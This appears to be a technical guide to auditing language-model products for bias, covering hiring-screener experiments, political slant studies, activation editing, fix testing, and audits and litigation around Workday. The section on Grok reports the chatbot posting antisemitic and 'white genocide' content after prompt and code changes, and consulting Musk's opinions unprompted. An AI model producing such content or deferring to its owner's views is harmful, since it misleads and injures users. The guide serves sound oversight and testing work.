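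Real scripts were flagged more often than generated ones partly because they were longer. They averaged nearly 12,000 words, compared with fewer than 600 for generated scripts, so they had many more chances to trigger a flag. But the models also seem to have toned down the plots, since the service flagged the most detailed summaries more often than the scripts GPT-4 wrote from them. A low flag rate can therefore mean that the model has already left out what the filter would have caught, so a tester should check whether the script still contains the events in the summary. ChatGPT also showed some flagged answers with only a warning instead of hiding them.

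Mahomed and colleagues tried to compare shows by the identities they portray, but had too few episodes for firm conclusions. No newer audit seems to have repeated the experiment on fiction. The closest, *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ran real therapy sessions through OpenAI's service, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. Two other studies recorded how filters affected people who used language models for games and comedy. In *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (2025), OpenAI's filters disrupted combat scenes for some players of a fantasy game. Comedians interviewed for *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) objected that filters stopped them from trying offensive material and discarding it themselves.

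Image products can block a request before or after generating the image. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) audited five generators and found that they most often rejected the prompt, but sometimes made the image and then withheld it. Midjourney blocked the fewest prompts, and Microsoft's version of DALL-E 3 blocked the most.

Filters can also change who appears in the stories that remain. Suppose a model writes 100 war stories about each of two groups, and the filter blocks 5 about group A and 25 about group B. The filter alone lowers group B's share of the stories from 50% to 44%. Testers should count the characters from each group before and after the filter. They can then use matched plots, which change the group but keep the same battle and deaths, to check whether the filter reacts to the group or to the violence.

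## Finding the setting responsible and checking a fix

In hiring prompts, the effect of one setting on an outcome gap depends on the other settings. In the experiment by Karvonen and Marks, a short rationale removed most of the gap that company text had produced, and a selectivity rule brought it back. Starting from a simple version of the product and switching on one setting at a time to see which one widens the gap can therefore point to the wrong setting to change.

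### Two settings and four configurations

Suppose a résumé screener has two optional settings, a company text and a request to reason before the verdict. A tester measures the racial gap in all four combinations, in percentage points:

| | Verdict only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| No company text | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Company text | 7 | 1 |

If the tester had changed one setting at a time, starting from the top left, company text would seem to add 6.5 points to the gap and reasoning would seem to do nothing. Adding the two effects predicts a 7-point gap with both settings on, but the actual gap is 1 point. If the tester had instead started from a deployed product with both settings on, removing the company text would have narrowed the gap by only half a point. The text would look harmless, even though it would produce a 7-point gap for any employer who switched off reasoning to save money.

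The *interaction* measures how far the combined effect departs from the sum of the separate effects:

I = G(both) − G(text only) − G(reasoning only) + G(neither) = 1 − 7 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −6

The company text and the missing rationale together produce the 7-point gap here, and changing either one nearly removes it.

Interactions are harder to measure than gaps. An interaction combines four gaps, so its standard error is twice that of a single gap. At a flip rate of 12%, detecting an interaction of 6 points takes roughly

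n ≈ 7.84 × 4 × 0.12 / 0.06² ≈ 1,050 pairs per configuration

and detecting one of 3 points takes four times as many. The tester also needs all the combinations. Karvonen and Marks's main results for the commercial models cover only four of the eight combinations of company text, reasoning and selectivity. They include no run with the selectivity rule and a plain yes or no, for example, so they can't show whether the rule widens the gap more with reasoning or without it.

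### Testing many settings together

A *factorial test* runs every combination of the chosen settings. Five settings with two versions each make 2⁵, or 32, configurations, and every run helps to measure every setting. With 100 pairs in each configuration, the tester compares 1,600 pairs with company text to 1,600 without it, then regroups the same 3,200 pairs to measure the effect of reasoning. Changing one setting at a time would spread the 3,200 pairs over six configurations, so each comparison would have about 533 pairs on each side and a standard error 1.7 times as large.

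With more settings, a full factorial test becomes impractical. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, varied eight features of a political questionnaire, including its language, the wording of the instructions and the order of the options. These features allow 134,400 combinations. They tested 300 at a time, chosen by *Latin hypercube sampling*, which covers the versions of each setting evenly. For instance, each of the 14 languages appeared in about 21 of the 300 configurations.

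A sample like this can measure the average effect of each setting but not every interaction, as Debevc and colleagues acknowledge. It can also miss rare problems. If only 1% of configurations produce a large gap, 300 random draws will miss all of them about 5% of the time. A vendor can reduce this risk by sampling from the configurations its customers use and running a full factorial test on the two or three settings most likely to interact.

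Studies with many settings often report a *share of variance* for each one:

share = variation the setting accounts for / total variation

In the two-by-two example, the average gap is 2.25 points, and the squared distances of the four gaps from that average add up to 30.25. Company text accounts for 12.25 of this total, reasoning for 9 and their interaction for 9, so the shares are about 40%, 30% and 30%. These shares don't show whether a setting widens or narrows the gap. Reasoning's 30% comes from narrowing it, but a reader who saw only the shares might decide to remove reasoning.

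### Shares of variance in political slant

Some of the largest studies of this kind concern *political slant*, a model's tendency to answer political questions from one side. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, had seven leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rate their agreement with 70 political statements. In twelve conditions, the system prompt described a political role in 70 to 250 words, from a moderate economic left-winger to a hardline social authoritarian. A thirteenth condition had no role. With ten repetitions, this gave 63,700 responses, which the researchers combined into scores from 0 to 100. The table shows how much of the variance in two of these scores each source explains:

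| Score | Assigned role | Model | Interaction of role and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 88.2% | 2.5% | 8.4% |
| Society (progress or tradition) | 93.1% | 0.7% | 5.1% |

The role affected the scores far more than the choice of model did, and models differed more in how they responded to roles than in their average position. Prompt length doesn't seem to explain the role's effect. In a check on DeepSeek V3.1, a politically neutral role of similar length moved the scores by 4 points, while the four most extreme roles moved them by 38 on average.

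But the shares depend heavily on which roles the researchers chose. Suppose differences between models give a score a standard deviation of 5 points. If the roles are mild and also produce a standard deviation of 5, they account for 25 / (25 + 25), or 50%, of the variance. If the roles are extreme and produce a standard deviation of 15, their share rises to 225 / (225 + 25), or 90%, even though the models are the same.

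Bućan and colleagues accept that the roles' large share of the variance is "partly by construction", because they picked roles that span the political range. They treat the models' small share as a real finding, since a model whose answers changed little with the role could have raised it. However, if the other models' answers still shifted left and right with the role, such a model would mostly have raised the share due to the interaction between model and role. They also cite an audit of 26 models by Sakhawat and colleagues that kept the role fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire. In that audit, differences between models accounted for more than 90% of the variance.

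*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller shares for assigned roles. Five models wrote short comments on 450 invented news items while playing one of three roles based on the Pew Research Center's typology of US political groups. In some conditions, the user also stated an identity, an opinion or both. Three other models rated each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The role explained about 11% to 25% of the variance in these ratings, depending on the model, and differences between the news items explained 58% to 66%.

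The roles' share was probably lower in this study because they were ordinary profiles rather than extreme positions at three levels of intensity. The unit of analysis also affects the share. Fu and colleagues analysed single comments. The shares in Bućan's study must refer to scores averaged over many statements, because only about 1% of the variance was unexplained and answers to single statements would vary far more. Suppose a role accounts for 25% of the variance in single answers and differences between questions account for the other 75%. Averaging over 70 randomly chosen questions shrinks the second part from 75 to about 1.1 (75 / 70), which raises the role's share to 96%.

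Which setting is responsible can depend on the outcome too. Fu and colleagues also measured how far a user's identity or opinion moved a comment from the model's starting position. The assigned role explained at most 1.3% of the variance in that distance. Assigning a centrist role to stop an assistant from echoing its users' politics would probably change its starting position but hardly change how far users can move it.

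The same study gives another example of settings whose effects don't simply add. Across 13 models, stating both an identity and an opinion moved comments by 3.8 to 7.1 points on average, while the separate effects summed to between 6.6 and 10.5. These are averages of absolute changes, which count random variation as movement, so adding two of them overstates the expected total. The effects also varied by model. Kimi K2.5 followed the user's identity strongly but moved away from the user's opinion, whereas Llama 3.3 70B responded more to opinions. A fix aimed at identity could therefore help with Kimi K2.5 but do little for Llama 3.3 70B.

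The size of a particular change is usually more useful to a deployer than a share of variance. A tester who reports that "removing the company text lowers the gap from 7 points to 0.5 when reasoning is off" tells the deployer which versions they compared and under what conditions.

The results should give the value before and after each change, because the change alone can still mislead. In Bućan's study, the hardline right-wing economic role moved the models 52 points on average, and its left-wing counterpart moved them 38. Six of the seven models started on the economic left, so they had further to move to reach the right-wing target. The models ended up slightly closer to the left-wing target (8 points away) than to the right-wing one (11 points), so the larger change doesn't show that they are easier to push to the right.

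Testing only two versions of a setting may also not be enough. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers in the most radical left-wing role than in the next milder one, so a tester who compared only the most radical role with no role would have underestimated how far a role could shift those models' answers. Settings that come in degrees, such as the strictness of a hiring rule, need to be tested at three or more levels.

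### Language, temperature and compression

Debevc and colleagues varied settings that the other two studies mostly kept fixed. They gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models of different sizes the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online test with economic and social scales from −10 to 10. They varied the language and wording, and also *quantization*, which stores a model's internal numbers less precisely so that the model needs less memory. They tested the models at 16, 8 and 4 bits per number.

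Assigned roles again had the largest effects in the bigger models. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.7 on the economic scale without a role, −7.4 as a Marxist and +6.9 as a free-market supporter. Changing the language often shifted scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points but usually left the roles in the same order. Quantization had the smallest effect in the four largest models. This is somewhat reassuring for deployers who run compressed models, but the scores are political averages, and compression could still change a hiring gap. The test should use the compressed version that the product runs.

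The study also separates two kinds of instability. If C is the score and s a configuration, then

Var(C) = average over s of Var(C | s) + variance over s of E(C | s)

The first term is random variation within a configuration, and the second is variation between configurations. Lowering the temperature can move variation from the first term to the second. Suppose a model agrees with a statement 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another. Counting agreement as 1 and disagreement as 0, the variance is 0.24 within the wordings and 0.01 between them. At temperature zero, the model always agrees under the first wording and never under the second, so the variance is 0 within the wordings and 0.25 between them. The total is 0.25 in both cases.

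Debevc and colleagues found that total variation in the larger models stayed roughly the same as the temperature was lowered, but the models became more sensitive to the prompt. A product at temperature zero can therefore give the same verdict every time it runs on a prompt and a different verdict after a trivial edit to that prompt.

Effects on questionnaire answers may not carry over to a product's decisions. When the researchers gave the same models 13,320 texts to check for hate speech, the political roles had only modest effects on the estimated probability of hate. But this analysis pooled attacks on ten groups, which could hide effects like those Civelli and colleagues found for attacks on particular political groups.

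### Comparing possible fixes

Knowing which settings produce a gap narrows the choice of fix, but the easiest setting to change may not give the most durable result:

| Fix | Who can apply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New anti-bias instruction | Deployer | Works differently in each model and configuration |
| Reasoning before the verdict | Deployer | A stricter selection rule can bring the gap back |
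| Removing names | Deployer | Colleges and hobbies can still suggest a group |
| Extracted facts and a fixed rule | Deployer | Bias can enter fields that require judgement |
| A system prompt rewritten for each request, as in FairPro | Operator of the image generator | Large imbalances remained |
| Editing the model's internal representation of a group | Anyone who runs the model itself | Can change other decisions |

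The last option doesn't depend on the model obeying an instruction. Karvonen and Marks used a version called *affine concept editing*, which changes the model's calculations while it reads the prompt.

### Editing how a model represents race and gender

At each layer, a model represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Race and gender tend to shift activations in particular directions, and the method removes differences along those directions. It has four steps, which the researchers carried out separately for each layer and for race and gender:

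1. Collect the model's activations on short artificial scenarios about people from two groups, and average them for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Find the direction that separates the groups, u = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + 0.0001), and scale it to length 1. Here σ is the standard deviation of each number in the list, so numbers that vary a lot anyway count for less.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along this direction, b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u). The dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives the position along u.
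4. While the model reads a real prompt, replace every activation v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

With both race and gender, the last step subtracts one such term for each. As an example with race alone, suppose an activation has only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8), and the same résumé produces (5, 10) under a White name and (−1, 2) under a Black name. Their positions along u are 11 and 1, so the midpoint b is 6. The first activation becomes (5, 10) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2, 6), and the second becomes (−1, 2) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2, 6), so the later calculations receive the same activation for both names.

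In a real model the match is only approximate, because names also change activations in other directions. The researchers moved activations to the midpoint because setting the position to zero badly damaged the Gemma 3 models in early trials.

They tested the edit on four downloadable models, with Meta's text in the prompt and yes-or-no answers. The table shows average interview rates over the four anti-bias instructions, together with the change in accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge:

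| Model | White applicants, before and after | Black applicants, before and after | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9%, then 33.2% | 45.5%, then 32.7% | −0.1 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3%, then 66.9% | 58.6%, then 67.1% | −3.7 points |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2%, then 86.5% | 85.1%, then 86.9% | −1.1 points |
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5%, then 79.5% | 80.7%, then 79.1% | −0.5 points |

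After the edit, the racial gap fell below 1 point in all four models. Karvonen and Marks report that gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. In a different configuration, with General Motors' text and a selectivity rule, no racial gap exceeded 1.8 points under any instruction. This is a demanding test because the directions came from artificial scenarios unrelated to the company texts.

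The limit of 2.5 points applies to averages over the four instructions, in which opposite gaps can cancel out. Under individual instructions, larger gaps remained or appeared after the edit. With Meta's text and the assumption check, Gemma-3 12B's gender gap grew from 3.6 to 5.4 points in favour of women. In the test with college names, its racial gap under the two-way warning went from 8.6 points in favour of the historically Black colleges to 4.5 points in favour of the mostly White ones. Each figure comes from only about 220 pairs, so chance may explain part of these gaps. But with college names, the edited model favoured the mostly White colleges under all four instructions, by 2.1 points on average, which suggests a slight overcorrection.

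The interview rates also show that the gap can close in different ways. In Mistral, it closed because Black applicants' rate fell by almost 13 points while White applicants' rate barely changed. In Gemma-3 12B, both rates rose, and the overall acceptance rate increased by 13.5 points. The paper attributes such changes mainly to correcting bias, but closing the gap doesn't by itself explain why White applicants' rate rose by almost 19 points. Greater leniency explains little of the narrowing, since by a rough calculation the original preference would still have produced a gap of about 9 points at the new acceptance rate.

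The method requires access to the model's internal calculations, so a deployer who uses GPT-4o or Claude through an API can't apply it, although the provider could. The experiment covered only two racial groups and two genders, so an edited model could still treat older or disabled applicants differently.

Making a model less aware of race may not always reduce bias. In the word-pairing experiment by Sun and colleagues, the model produced fewer biased pairings when the researchers made it represent "black" more clearly as a race. Word pairing is very different from hiring, but the result is a reason to test the effect of an edit in each product.

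### Differences that remain inside a model

A fix can also remove a gap from the decisions while the model still represents the groups differently. Fuentes and Mueller (*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, 2026) looked for such differences in three small models, Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They averaged each model's activations separately for sentences by experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and by novices, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction for competence. They then measured how far the activations lay along this direction when a user asked a work question and mentioned a gender, race or income.

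These cues changed the competence signal more than the answers. In Gemma-2 2B, for instance, the signal was stronger for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users, while the reading level of the answers hardly varied with race or gender. Cues of low or high income affected the answers too. The paper is not entirely consistent about race and gender, because one caption reports no significant differences for either.

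The evidence that the signal can affect decisions is clearer. On 111 IT résumés, Gemma-2 2B recommended hiring 49.6% of the time. Pushing its activations towards expertise raised the rate to 74.6%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 24.8%. Without this intervention, hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups, although the paper reports group differences in the signal.

The signal may not represent competence in every model. In Llama 3 8B, rejected candidates often scored higher on it than accepted ones. Llama also accepted about 95% of candidates, so a large gap in acceptance rates was unlikely to appear. Nobody has tested whether the hidden differences would produce a gap under a stricter rule or a longer prompt. The study gives testers a reason to check a fix in new configurations, but a difference inside the model doesn't prove that it treats applicants unequally.

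### Models that look fair because they can't judge

A gap also disappears if a model gives everyone the same score. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested for this in 13 free variants of eight chatbots. The chatbots scored three invented résumés, each written for a different job, from 1 to 100. Each résumé appeared under 18 names that suggested a race and gender, and once without a name. On two of the three résumés, the fast version of Grok appeared perfectly fair because it gave every group the same average score as the nameless résumé.

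Webster then submitted the nameless résumés for the wrong jobs. For a post as HR manager, two of the chatbots gave these scores:

| Résumé | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|
| HR manager | 83 | 92 |
| Call-centre team manager in banking | 61 | 92 |
| Senior finance manager | 24 | 89 |

Whether the résumé matched the job explained 79% of the variance in ChatGPT's scores and none in Grok's. Webster also gave the chatbots service-industry résumés for a finance director job. One was full of finance terms in meaningless contexts, such as overhearing conversations about working capital. A competent screener should give this résumé a low score, but the chatbots varied widely in how easily the terms misled them.

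The study used only three résumés and chatbots from mid-2025, so its results can't be used to rank today's products, but they show why a fairness test needs to be paired with a test of competence. Political tests have the same problem. Gemma 3 1B scored near the centre of the Political Compass in every role, but Debevc and colleagues found that its answers pointed in the expected direction only 50% of the time, as random answers would. Its central position was therefore not evidence of moderate views.

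### Accepting or rejecting a fix

Before developing a fix, the tester should set aside some configurations, résumés and names for testing it. These should include settings that could interact with the fix. For example, if the fix is to have the model reason before giving its verdict, the tester should check it under a strict selection rule.

Since a small test can easily miss a gap, the tester should first decide how large a gap is acceptable, say 2 points in either direction, and accept the fix only if the whole 95% interval lies within that range. This also catches a reversed gap. If the true gap is zero and the flip rate is 8%, an 80% chance of passing takes roughly

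n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.08 / 0.02² ≈ 2,100 pairs per configuration

With 220 pairs, the interval would extend almost 4 points in each direction, so even a perfect fix could not pass.

The test should also cover groups and outcomes that the fix doesn't target. In a smaller experiment by Bućan and colleagues, roles that stated only economic and governmental positions still shifted the models' scores on social questions by 32 to 62 points. A fix for racial bias could similarly change how the model treats different age groups or how it words assessments.

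To check that a fix hasn't made the product worse at screening, the tester needs pairs of applicants where recruiters agree that one is suitable and the other is not. The share of pairs that the product ranks correctly should stay about the same after the fix. A general test such as MMLU can reveal serious damage to a model, but it doesn't measure how well the model screens résumés.

Suppose four candidate fixes produce these results, where a positive gap favours group A:

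| Version | Gap in the original configurations | Gap in the reserved configurations | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 7 points | 6 points | 92% |
| New instruction | 1 point | 5 points | 92% |
| Moderate edit of the model | 0.5 points | −0.5 points | 91% |
| Strong edit of the model | −1 point | −4 points | 90% |
| Coarser scores | 0 points | 0 points | 54% |

The new instruction works only in the configurations the tester used to develop it, and the strong edit puts group A at a disadvantage in new ones. Coarser scores close the gap by making the product nearly useless, since it then ranks pairs little better than guessing, which would get 50% right. Only the moderate edit passes, provided its intervals stay within 2 points. If it also changes the acceptance rate, the tester should adjust the selection rule to restore the old rate and run the reserved configurations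 again.

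## Recording the configuration and repeating the test after release

Even a fix that passes in reserved configurations can stop working when the product changes. In August 2026 Workday, a US company whose hiring software many employers use, offered customers a new version of Spotlight, a tool that grades each application from A to D against the job's requirements. According to the release note, Workday's *Wednesday, 5th August* (2026), the older version translated the requirements into a preset framework. In the new version, a language model checks each requirement against the résumé, and the basic requirements determine whether an applicant gets an A or B rather than a C or D.

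Secretariat, an outside firm, finished a bias audit of Spotlight on 20 March 2026. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* reports that the audit found no evidence of disparate impact. The audit covered only Workday's own applicants for five types of job around New York City, and Workday warns that results may differ with other job requirements, settings and review processes. An employer that switched on the language model in August would have had a recent audit of a grading method it no longer used.

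### What a test record contains

A test record should let someone else rebuild the configuration and run the test again:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider and any compression |
| Prompts | The full text sent to the model, including company text, stored memories and retrieved documents |
| Sampling | Temperature, reasoning setting and number of runs |
| Output format | Allowed answers, order of candidates and any constrained decoding |
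| Filters | Name, version, thresholds and what the product does after a block |
| Decision rule | Cut-off, share of applicants selected and the reviewer's role |
| Data | Every matched pair, with any labels and who assigned them |
| Analysis | Comparisons chosen beforehand, treatment of refusals and the code |
| Dates | When each run took place |

The prompt is the easiest item to record wrongly. Developers usually keep a template, and the product's software fills in the rest when a request arrives. Testers should save the completed request, because the template won't show whether the software shortened a company's text or added a memory.

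The record should also include the model's raw answers, so that another tester can recount the refusals or apply a different cut-off. Nobody can produce those answers again once the provider retires the model.

A vendor that doesn't want to publish its prompt can give the full record to an auditor and publish only a *hash* of the prompt, a short code calculated from the text. Changing even one character of the prompt changes the hash. If the prompt later comes out in a lawsuit, anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the published one to check whether it is the prompt the auditor tested.

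### Changes that call for a new test

Not every change requires the whole test again:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | The full test |
| Edited system prompt or new company text | The main outcome under the old and new wording, with the settings most likely to interact |
| New memory feature or source of retrieved text | The test of where personal information appears |
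| New filter or threshold | Both kinds of error, for each group |
| New cut-off, or a different pool of applicants | The selection rates, recalculated from saved scores |
| New language, country or kind of job | The full test, with new matched pairs |

Workday's release lets customers try the language model on selected vacancies first and have vacancies graded again with the old method, so a tester can compare both grades for the same applicants. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each. The language model moves 60 applicants in group A into the top two grades and 20 out of them, while in group B it moves 30 in and 50 out. The share of applicants in the top two grades rises by 4 percentage points in group A and falls by 2 in group B, so the switch shifts the gap by 6 points in A's favour.

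After a full rollout, the old version still grades applications for vacancies that were already open. A company-wide impact ratio for those months would combine results from both versions, so the record should state which version graded each application.

To detect unannounced changes to a hosted model, a deployer can regularly send the same 500 résumés through the product and compare the decisions with saved ones. If 4% normally differ by chance, about 20 will differ each time, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. More than 33 differences would be a good reason to investigate. This check can show that something has changed, but not whether the change favours a group. Determining that requires a new matched test.

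### Grok in May and July 2025

Two incidents involving Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, show how quickly a configuration change can do damage. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* reports that in May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, including a video of a cat drinking water. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

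*xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* reports that xAI did not disclose the altered text or who had changed it. The only available wording came from Grok's replies to users, which described an instruction to treat the claim of "white genocide" as real and mention it even when irrelevant. Models can invent such text, so this is weak evidence of what the prompt contained. xAI promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on prompt changes, and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code.

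In July, outsiders could therefore see one of the changes. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Some replies contained Nazi references that no user had asked for, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI paused Grok's replies, and Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

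xAI's later explanation concerned a different change. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to software that runs before the bot had brought back old code. The update was active for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users, according to the company's statement, which The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* quotes. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* adds that an outdated instruction had led Grok to mirror the tone and context of the posts it was answering. xAI removed the code, rebuilt the system around it and promised to publish the new prompt.

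The company stressed that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. The change itself may have been, but another model might have responded differently to the same instructions. The public line and the old code arrived within days of each other. To separate their effects, a tester would need to run four versions of the product, one for each combination of the two changes, on the same posts. Some of those posts would have to be extremist, because harmless ones might not reveal the fault.

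A monitoring check at one random moment each week would have had about a 10% chance (16 / 168) of falling within those 16 hours, and a daily check would have had a 67% chance. Testing each update before release doesn't depend on chance timing.

### What published prompts reveal

When a provider publishes its prompt, outsiders can see when the wording changes and, if the provider offers access to the model, run the same text on it. They can't confirm that the product sends exactly this text, or see the posts, memories or instructions that other software adds. The old code of July 2025 caused a change of this kind, outside the published prompt.

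Even the wording of a published prompt can be hard to establish. After the July incident, BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reported that xAI seemed to have removed the permission to be politically incorrect. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found that permission, limited to well-substantiated claims, in the published instructions for Grok 4. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* offers a possible explanation, that xAI had removed the permission for Grok 3 but allowed it for Grok 4. Anyone who cites a published prompt should therefore record the product, the file version and the date.

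A model can also behave in ways its prompt doesn't mention. Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering some contentious questions, although its system prompt didn't tell it to. Willison suggested that the model had learned who owned xAI. xAI then added an instruction to reach conclusions independently of Musk's and xAI's stated beliefs. The problem was found by asking the product contentious questions, and reading the earlier prompt would not have revealed it.

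Laboratories publish bias scores, such as the BBQ result for gpt-oss-safeguard, in a *system card*, a document about a model's tests. Before relying on such a score, a deployer should check the card for the system prompt, the filter settings and how refusals were treated. If any of these differs from the deployer's product, the score is for a different configuration.

### Audits that pool different jobs

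New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent bias audit every year and to notify candidates. The city has enforced it since July 2023. Fines reach $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts separately, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing misrouted complaints and superficial reviews of published audits. Bommasani and colleagues note that employers also have some discretion in deciding whether the law covers their tool.

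An annual audit can miss a change made the month after it. It can also miss existing gaps if it combines different jobs, as the pymetrics data discussed earlier demonstrated. Suppose a tool screens applicants for two jobs:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 160 of 200 (80%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Job 2 | 240 of 800 (30%) | 105 of 500 (21%) | 0.70 |
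| Both jobs | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 405 of 1,000 (40.5%) | No disadvantage |

Group B fails the four-fifths rule in both jobs, but its overall selection rate is slightly higher than Group A's because more of B's applicants chose the job with the higher selection rate.

Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out, and Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, says this is roughly what they found (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). The published results only partly fit this explanation, because strong reversals were rare. After correction for multiple tests, just 0.5% of positions had adverse impact against White applicants. Simple averaging may matter more, since an overall ratio of 0.90 can combine many positions near 1 with some well below 0.8.

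Grouping similar jobs didn't solve the problem:

| Type of job | Impact ratio for Black applicants | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 0.87 | 14.7% |
| Business and finance | 0.83 | 13.9% |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.81 | 16.7% |
| Sales | 0.94 | 3.1% |

All four types pass the four-fifths rule. In the positions with adverse impact, about 40,800 more applications from Black and Asian applicants would have passed if the tool had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most selected group.

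Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure each position separately. The difficulty is that many positions have too few applicants. To detect a difference between selection rates of 50% and 40%, an auditor needs roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 380 applicants per group

The average position in the pymetrics data received 2,404 applications, and 3.6% of applicants said they were Black, which would be about 86 people. The researchers could calculate a ratio for Black applicants in only 772 of 1,746 positions. For the rest, an auditor could use matched pairs, which don't depend on who applies. To test pymetrics this way, the auditor would need matched sets of game results instead of résumés.

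### Who answers for a configuration

When a tool disadvantages a group, the vendor can blame the employer's settings, and the employer can blame the vendor's model. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, may clarify how far a vendor is liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). He and the other plaintiffs allege discrimination based on race, age, disability and sex. Workday denies this and says its technology looks only at job qualifications. The court has not found that the software discriminated against anyone.

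The court has so far ruled on which claims may proceed. Early in the case, it held that Workday could be an "agent" of its customers, because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday the task of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*). In May 2025 it provisionally allowed applicants to join a nationwide age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have joined.

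On 22 June 2026 the judge let claims under California law proceed. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people by using signs of illness, such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had added it without permission. Under the California law, a vendor can be directly liable for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers are liable, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

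The latest ruling, which Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists under 6 July 2026, refused Workday an immediate appeal over the age claims. Those claims rest on *disparate impact*, under which adverse impact can be unlawful even without intent to discriminate. A later appeal could still change the outcome, because two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held, according to HR Dive, that the age discrimination law doesn't give job applicants this protection.

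In November, Workday asked the court to break up the group of 15,000 and reject broader groups that could include millions of applicants. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those who joined. It also says the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that did not. This is weak evidence that the tools are fair, because most applications fail either way and the comparison isn't between demographic groups. Much may still depend on records of which features were on when a person applied.

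Most of the disputed decisions probably did not involve a language model the way this month's products do. The proposed groups cover six years of applications, while Spotlight has had a language model only since August 2026, and only for customers who ask for it. Another disputed feature, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job posting and the application and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low" (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). It is unclear whether Candidate Skills Match uses a language model. The experiments on models such as GPT-4o are therefore poor evidence of what Workday's tools did.

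The plaintiffs have struggled to get test data. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias tests confidential, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also found that Workday didn't control its customers' applicant data, although some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. For this reason, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. An employer that wants to see a vendor's tests should therefore secure access in the contract.

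A Connecticut law gives employers a reason to record the configuration and repeat the test. Since October 2026, employers there can't defend against a discrimination claim by saying they used an automated tool, but the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of bias testing, as Mills reports. By contrast, a federal executive order of April 2025 told US agencies to give disparate-impact cases lower priority.

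### European duties and US federal purchasing

The European Union's AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Its providers must document the system and build in automatic logging. Deployers must assign human oversight, tell workers about the system and keep the logs for at least six months. A substantial modification to the system requires a new assessment, and a deployer that makes such a modification can become responsible for the provider's duties.

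Bommasani and colleagues say these duties begin on 2 August 2026. However, in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, so employers should check which date applies to them.

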